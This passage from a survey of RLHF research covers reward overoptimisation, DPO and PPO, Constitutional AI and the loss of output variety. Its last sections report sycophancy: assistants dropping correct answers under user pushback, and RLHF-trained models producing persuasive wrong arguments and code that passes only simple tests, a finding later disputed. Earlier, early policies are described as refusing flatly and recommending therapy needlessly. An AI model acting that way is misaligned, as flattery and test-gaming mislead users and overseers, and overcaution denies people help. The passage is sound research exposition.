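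Under PPO, which moves the policy much further, these methods delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, did prevent it without noticeably lowering the final score. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which did noticeably lower the score. That fits Gao and colleagues' view of the penalty as a form of early stopping, since a strong penalty also prevents improvement that was still available. Ensembles are still limited, because five models with the same pretraining and the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, and no way of combining their scores can reveal an error they all make.

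Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, changed the target instead of the reward model. For each prompt $x$ they had a human-written response $y_d$, and they trained the policy to match its score:

$$R_{\text{RCfD}}(x,y) = -\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

The policy now gains nothing by scoring higher than the human response. In one test, the reward was the probability that a frozen Llama 2 model assigned to the policy's text. Training the policy to maximise this reward produced repetitive, unnatural text that scored far higher than human writing. Training it to match the human response's score brought the average within 1% of the human level, and a judge model's rating of naturalness rose from 0.20 for the original model to 0.32.

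On positive film reviews, PPO without a KL penalty reached almost the highest possible reward with naturalness near zero, while the matching method stayed close to the scores of real reviews. PPO with a well-chosen KL coefficient could also stay close to those scores, but a slightly different coefficient changed the results drastically, and finding the right one took several training runs. The matching method avoids that search but needs a human response to every prompt. It also penalises a response for scoring above the human one, whether the response is actually better or exploits a flaw in the reward model.

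The oldest remedy, which Christiano and colleagues had recommended in 2017, is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated its value from their PPO formula. Suppose the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and suppose the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Each stage then contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$, and the total is

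$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Fresh labels therefore add $\beta d \log k$. Compared with a single stage, four stages add $1.39\,\beta d$ and sixteen add twice that. The gain offsets only the $\beta$ term, so fresh labels would not recover the reward lost to ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment. The formula must also fail for large $k$, since otherwise the reward would grow without limit.

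### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Methods like DPO also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model close to its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

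Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a weak KL constraint often peaked only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it declined little or not at all.

The PPO formula from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The experiment confirms that the win rate rises and then falls, but doesn't show which of these two formulas describes it.

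The cause differs from that in ordinary RLHF. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities the policy gives the two responses in each comparison. With three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one for $a$ over $b$ and one for $b$ over $a$, the loss is lowest whenever $a$ and $b$ are equally likely relative to the reference policy. This holds if the policy splits the probability evenly between them, but also if it gives nearly all of it to the third response, which no one has judged. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison and found that all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the data.

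Response length again contributed to overoptimisation, especially in smaller models, whose learned preferences correlated more strongly with length. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation, so the policies must have been exploiting other features too.

### Tests on current models

Research up to October 2026 supports the general shape of the 2022 curves and adds a rule for the amount of data, but the exact formulas now seem less certain than they did at first.

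The rule for data comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat optimisation as a search for the best of many responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

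where $p$ is the share of all responses that could suit a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is short. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and say nothing about any others, and the expected best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$.

The first term agrees with the 2022 finding that reward initially rises roughly with $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. The second sets a ceiling that rises slowly with the number of comparisons. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 37%. The practical advice is to let the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

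Aouad and colleagues tested the ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and statistical tests did not distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$ at that size. When the labels were clean, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the larger proxies. These results concern the height of the peak, and the bound levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, so it does not replace their account of the decline. The experiments also reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and the decline has been steepest when a policy is trained.

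*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies on creative writing. Its reward models were Qwen3 language models that read two stories and named the better one. Some gave only the verdict, and others first wrote out their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. The policies had up to 8 billion parameters and learned through an online form of DPO, which repeatedly draws new pairs of stories from the current policy and has the reward model judge them.

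The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human stories, but the gold model gave higher ratings to the policies trained with the answer-only judges in seven of eight matched settings. The average difference at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale means winning about two games in three. Five of the eight differences were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than training with a later version that had 82.3%. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly found that accuracy on comparisons hardly predicted policy quality in DPO and SLiC. Accuracy on a benchmark of fixed comparisons is therefore a poor predictor of how well a reward model will work when a policy is optimised against it.

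Declines in policies' ratings remained common. From peak to final rating, policies lost an average of 60 points with answer-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. In one run, a policy trained by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 803, then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. New pairs of stories did not prevent such declines, because the same fixed judge labelled every pair. Larger judges usually helped, even when they were larger than the policy, in line with the 2022 results. Raychev and colleagues did not fit a law in KL divergence because their surviving KL records were too unreliable.

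Their comparison of the two kinds of judge depends heavily on the gold model, which was an answer-only Qwen3 model and may have favoured policies trained with answer-only judges. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle the matter. Outputs also lost variety despite their high ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line.

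## AI-written labels and direct preference optimisation, from 2022

Gao and colleagues estimated how much fresh labels would help as a policy changes, but they did not collect any. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had done so a few months earlier. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they retrained their reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks, gathering new comparisons from the latest policies each time. Later that year Anthropic had a language model write many of the labels, and in 2023 a group based at Stanford University removed the separate reward model. Both changes kept the objective, which is one number per response minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

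### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Crowdworkers chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, that offered two replies at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

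| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to act as if it had a prompt full of good conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, choosing the best of several samples (usually 16) with an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies from reinforcement learning, updated weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. They vetted workers by how well they wrote, not by whether they chose the same replies as the researchers. The two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for the 2020 summaries.

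A reward model trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind. If the two qualities were unrelated, it would have scored about 50%. The lower score means they often conflict. For example, the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Reward models trained on both kinds of data could handle both, possibly by first classifying the request, and larger models did this better. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

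Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and already scores well on harmlessness. The comparisons also contained few examples of better replies, because workers had steered each conversation towards the worse one. The researchers wanted the model to explain its objection and perhaps talk the person out of a harmful plan, which they called "hostage negotiation", but the model mostly learned what not to do from the data. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

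To test the weekly updates, the team trained two policies on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One set came entirely from the first source in the table, and the other came equally from all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so fresh labels helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. The reward model was still unreliable. Its accuracy was 74% on the oldest comparisons and 67% on the newest, where both replies tended to be good, and its predictions did not match crowdworkers' ratings of the updated policies.

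InstructGPT had done worse on some academic tasks after training, a loss known as an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues found a similar loss in small models, but after training, their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tasks without worked examples and about as well on tasks with them. They did not mix in pretraining data, and their KL coefficient was only 0.001, so a drift of 100 nats lowered the score by 0.1 points. They thought the KL penalty might be unnecessary.

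### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues later plotted their results against the same quantity.

A small change to the starting policy, of size $\delta$ in a useful direction, raises the reward roughly in proportion to $\delta$, because nothing had yet optimised that policy for reward. KL divergence is 0 at the starting policy and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum there, and a smooth quantity grows with $\delta^2$ near its minimum. The reward gain is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$.

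Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0. Choosing the higher-reward response 55% of the time raises the average reward by 0.05, with a KL divergence of 0.005 nats from the original policy. Choosing it 60% of the time doubles the gain to 0.10 but quadruples the divergence to 0.020 nats.

Bai and colleagues conjecture that while the line stays straight, training may be concentrating the model on replies it could already write instead of teaching it new skills. A straight line doesn't show that the replies are improving. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first scored it higher than the second.

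### Labels from a language model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Their objection to human labels was partly that nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out what they reward. They replaced the harmlessness labels with 16 written principles, the "constitution", which they admit to having chosen in a fairly ad hoc way. The method's first stage is supervised:

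1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that is meant to elicit something harmful. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for the purpose.
2. The researchers pick a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its answer accordingly. It writes that hacking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer. The new version advises against the idea and gives the reasons.
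4. They repeat the criticism and rewriting until they have four revisions, drawing a principle at random each time.
5. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and the revised answers, together with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

People had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335.

The second stage is RLHF with a language model in place of the human labellers for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model generates two responses to each harmful prompt. The researchers give another language model, the feedback model, the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two responses, labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers take the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B", rescale them to add up to 1,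 and use them as the label. They then train a reward model on these labels and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and optimise the policy against it.

So written reasons enter the process twice, but neither training signal includes them. The fine-tuning examples in the first stage contain only the prompt and the revision. The criticism may not have mattered much for large models, which did about as well when the researchers asked for a revision directly. Many of the criticisms were also inaccurate or overstated. Small models did benefit from writing them.

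In the second stage, Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This improved its accuracy on a test of 438 comparisons, but once the model had argued for an option, it gave that option a probability close to 1, and policies trained on these labels gave extreme responses. The researchers got the best results by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The most persuasive argument and a barely adequate one could then produce the same 60% label, which under the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41 points. The reward model then averages over labels made under different principles, so its score for a response does not show which principle the response broke. Rubric grading later kept written criteria in the scoring itself.

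Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies more harmless than policies trained on human harmlessness labels, and the new policies were almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned objection to an evasive answer, while the human labels dated from the earlier project, in which workers had often rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clearer instructions rather than from using a model as labeller. With too much training, the policies could also become overoptimised and respond to most provocative prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

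### The best policy under a KL penalty

The best policy for a reward with a KL penalty has an exact formula, which came up earlier with the 2020 summaries. At that policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective, so $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

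The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and their scores are 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are 2.72 and 1, so the best policy gives the first response 73% and the second 27%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the first response gets more than 99.99%. Dividing $\beta$ by 10 has the same effect as multiplying every score by 10.

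### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula in reverse. If every reward has a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives that reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term would be a problem if anyone had to compute it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap between two scores, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. What remains is the policy's implied reward. With the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, it is

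$$s_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

and putting it into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. The preferred response has a log probability of −42 under the reference policy and −40 under the policy being trained, so its implied reward is 0.2. The rejected response's log probability has fallen from −44 to −45, so its implied reward is −0.1. The gap of 0.3 between the rewards gives a predicted probability of 57% that people would choose the preferred response. The loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the two policies were identical.

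Each update raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by the probability of the wrong choice, as in reward-model training. In this example the weight is 0.43. For a pair that the policy ranked in the wrong order by 3 points, it would be 0.95. Without this weight, training could make the text degenerate.

DPO needs far fewer computing resources than PPO because it doesn't use a separate reward model or a value function, and it trains on a fixed set of comparisons instead of generating new text throughout training.

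DPO still relies on a scalar reward, because the policy now serves as the reward model. The logarithm of the probability ratio gives one number for each response, and the loss models each comparison using the difference between the two responses' numbers. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a ratio of this kind can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. They present this as a strength, since DPO can express any reward that a separate reward model could. But like a separate reward model, DPO cannot represent preferences that do not fit a scalar score.

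The labels still don't mark where a mistake occurs, either. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, but the label applies only to the total. If the preferred summary is better overall but gives a wrong date, the update raises the probability of the wrong date along with the rest of the summary.

### DPO against PPO

In theory the two methods share the same best policy, but DPO did better in the first experiments. Rafailov and colleagues trained 6-billion-parameter GPT-J models with each method to summarise Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human summaries and PPO 26%.

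The PPO results were probably not the best that PPO could do. For conversation, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform a base model that had no preference training, so they used the best of 128 samples as a stand-in for PPO. On Reddit posts, Huang and colleagues later reached a win rate of nearly 80% with PPO and a model of similar size, although GPT-3.5 was the judge.

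In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned PPO more carefully. The changes that mattered most were larger batches, rescaled advantages and a reference policy that slowly follows the policy being trained. PPO then outperformed DPO in all their tests, which ranged from conversation to competitive programming.

Xu and colleagues also point out that DPO can overoptimise because it can reach its lowest loss while giving most of the probability to a response that no one has compared. PPO's objective rules this out if the reference policy never gives that response, because the KL penalty would be infinite. This example is extreme, since real language models give almost every response some small probability. A milder version appeared in an experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even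 though it was missing from the comparisons.

A learned reward model may also overrate responses like these. PPO has some protection because it samples responses from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to them, while DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset.

Later work suggests that the choice between DPO and PPO matters less than the preference data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the main numbers from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), in which better preference data improved results by 8% and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. The 2026 paper recommends PPO when the comparisons cover too few kinds of response or the policy needs to explore beyond them, and estimates that it costs four to eight times as much as DPO. Its default choice is SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log probability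 per token, which reduces the bias towards long responses.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted method for training on preferences, and reports that a smaller mixture of carefully selected comparisons beat larger individual datasets. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that wrong labels can distort what DPO learns, so practitioners usually apply it to clean data and to models that have already had some alignment training. Overall, well-tuned PPO seems to have a modest advantage in quality, but many projects can reasonably give that up for DPO, which needs much less computation and is harder to get wrong.

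### Why the objective reduces variety

The formula for the best policy also predicts that preference training will make a model repeat itself. Suppose a fraction $p$ of people prefer response $a$ to response $b$, the reward model learns this exactly, and the reference policy finds the two equally likely. The gap in scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the best policy chooses $a$ with odds of $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$ to 1:

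| People who prefer $a$ | Policy's share for $a$, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 (2020 summaries) | β = 0.02 (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 83% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The policy varies as much as people's choices do only at $\beta = 1$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms: people have no strong preference between them, but the optimal policy still uses one nearly all the time. Policies in practice don't reach the optimum, so the table shows where training pushes them rather than where they end up.

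Stiennon and colleagues wanted the KL penalty to preserve variety. It keeps the original ratio between responses whose scores are exactly equal, as in the first row, but a learned reward model hardly ever gives two different texts exactly the same score. When scores are nearly equal, the penalty barely preserves the ratio at the usual values of $\beta$. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a stronger claim by GX-Chen and colleagues, that the target distribution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a single peak by construction.

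Without any penalty, maximising the average reward gives no reason to keep a second-best response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this objective causes mode collapse by itself, which would explain why careful tuning does not prevent it. Responses that the policy already gives often are sampled more in training, so they receive more updates. As a remedy, the paper proposes dividing each response's reward by the response's probability.

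### Measuring variety and generalisation

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning narrowed their models' output, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once to make up for it. Their trained models were also less than a tenth as likely as plain ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the loss of variety more systematically, using LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and scored their variety in three ways, by counting distinct sequences of up to five words, by comparing the responses' meanings, and by counting how often responses contradicted or implied each other. They then applied the same measures across prompts, using one response from each, to see whether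 a model writes the same way whatever the subject.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes results for summarisation in which RLHF greatly reduced the variety of responses to a single prompt compared with SFT. Variety across prompts fell less, and only on some measures. These results may not hold for every task.

Kirk and colleagues also tested the models on unfamiliar inputs, with GPT-4 as the judge. Models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news, and models trained to follow instructions were given new kinds, including some with several steps. RLHF did better than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and its advantage was larger when the new inputs differed more from the training data. The researchers caution that other measures, such as how far each model's performance dropped on unfamiliar inputs, gave less clear results.

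The SFT model in the instruction experiments had learned from text written by davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. The results therefore compare reinforcement learning with imitation of a model already trained by reinforcement learning. They do not measure how well a model generalises after imitating people.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the broader idea that imitation only memorises. On its decision-making tasks, supervised models failed on new instructions largely because every training example used the same prompt. With varied prompts and written-out reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model. If each question has $K$ possible answers, SFT generalises to new mixtures of the answers that each make up at least $1/\log K$ of the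 training examples. With 1,000 possible answers, that threshold is about 14%, which only a few answers per question could meet. Neither paper tests the summaries that Kirk and colleagues used, but both suggest that poor training examples explain some of the failures researchers had blamed on imitation.

Newer measurements mostly confirm the loss of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a 2025 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues that found the steepest drop at the DPO stage. It also cites a study by Verine and colleagues in which raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, did not restore the variety that training had removed. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in single-token predictions from variety in whole responses, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect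 them differently.

The main reply is that these measures count bad responses too. Suppose a base model writes 16 different stories, 4 of them good, and a preference-trained model writes only 8 different stories, all good. The base model has more variety overall, but the trained model produces twice as many good stories. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) adjusts for quality in this way and finds that preference-trained models have more variety among their high-quality outputs. This is consistent with Kirk and colleagues, since a model can lose variety overall while a larger share of what remains is usable. A model that keeps returning to the same 8 good stories would still be inadequate for someone who wants 100 different ones.

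*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares the variety in models' output with the variety in the text they are meant to resemble, and finds that some models vary too little and others too much. Further supervised fine-tuning brought both kinds closer to the target.

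## Answers that win approval without being right, from 2022

Preference training makes a policy better at producing what judges choose, and judges sometimes choose a wrong answer. They may lack the time or knowledge to check it, or it may match what they already believe. A reward model that scores such an answer highly has correctly predicted the judges' choice. Overoptimisation is a different problem, in which the score keeps rising after people have stopped liking the output. New labels can help with overoptimisation, but if they come from the same judges, they would repeat the judges' mistakes about which answers are right.

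Suppose a judge approves every correct answer, 30% of wrong answers that are poorly argued, and 60% of wrong answers that are well argued. A policy that argues poorly and is right half the time wins approval for 65% of its answers, while one that argues well and is right only 45% of the time wins approval for 78%. A reward model that predicted this judge's approval perfectly would give the less accurate policy the higher average reward.

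Approval and accuracy often go together. For example, PPO doubled InstructGPT's share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA. Researchers studying cases where the two diverge have mostly focused on sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

### Sycophancy in five assistants

In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF tended to pick the multiple-choice answer that matched a user's stated views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in open-ended answers from Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

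The researchers asked assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and sometimes added that the user liked, disliked or had written the text. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user liked it or had written it, and more negative when the user disliked it. In another test, the researchers credited famous poems to the wrong poet. Assistants that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" often discussed it as Sylvia Plath's if the user had said it was hers.

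The other two tests used factual questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27%, while GPT-4 was the least affected. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes then replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-4, for example, correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and named India.

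All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so these tests could not show whether feedback was the cause. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 marked how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted people's choices from those marks:

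$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply $a$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply $b$ has more, and 0 if there is no difference. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score gap split into one term per feature. It predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

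Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias towards agreement was small. But when the KL penalty is weak, training can turn even a small preference into a near-certain choice.

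### Optimising against a reward model that sometimes prefers flattery

Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply to a user who believed one of them: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

The reward model scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also usually preferred the explained correction, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to other people's mistaken beliefs, so wanting to hear that they were right cannot explain their errors.

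Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3 made the replies less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat a wrong attribution and to give biased feedback.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how a single reward model can have both effects. Let $a(y)$ be 1 if a reply endorses the user's mistake and 0 if it does not. As the penalty weakens and $1/\beta$ grows, the share of replies that endorse the mistake changes at the rate

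$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[a] = \text{Cov}_{\pi^*}(a, r)$$

The share rises if the endorsing replies score higher, on average, than the policy's other replies. The result therefore depends on what else the policy writes. Take two policies that both endorse the mistake half the time, with invented scores in the order that the Claude 2 reward model usually preferred, and set $\beta$ to 1:

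| Reply | Score | First policy, before → after | Second policy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive agreement | 1 | 50% → 62% | 50% → 42% |
| Bare correction | 0 | 40% → 18% | 10% → 3% |
| Explained correction | 1.5 | 10% → 20% | 40% → 55% |

The first policy becomes more sycophantic because most of its corrections come without an explanation. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.1 would lower its share of agreement to about 3%, since the explained correction has the highest score. On a hard misconception, agreement might score highest, and stronger optimisation would then increase that share.

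Sharma and colleagues also began each conversation that the reward model scored with a request for truthful answers and a promise to give them. The same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic replies, so it could already detect some of the errors it was rewarding.

### Evaluators with three minutes or ten

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes people worse at judging its answers. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote a program.

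The researchers trained both models with SFT and then PPO. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. In a pilot study, people had judged programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The two-test reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another.

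The researchers then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question, while the programmers could run the code and had ten minutes. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had produced the output.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
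|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions that both the original and trained models got wrong, so it shows that the wrong answers had become more convincing. In the first column, evaluators did worse than chance.

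The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the original model's, so their extra errors did not come from less effort.

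Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. The models became more accurate, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the other rewards caused the problem, though in the reading experiment the correctness reward depended only on the choice of answer, so training did not favor persuasive arguments.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to serious bugs. Wen and colleagues' own summary of their data shows one problem: the inputs to the task-specific reward model included the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, the model could score how plausible an argument sounded but had little basis for scoring whether it was right. The critics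 add that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. They fixed the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims.

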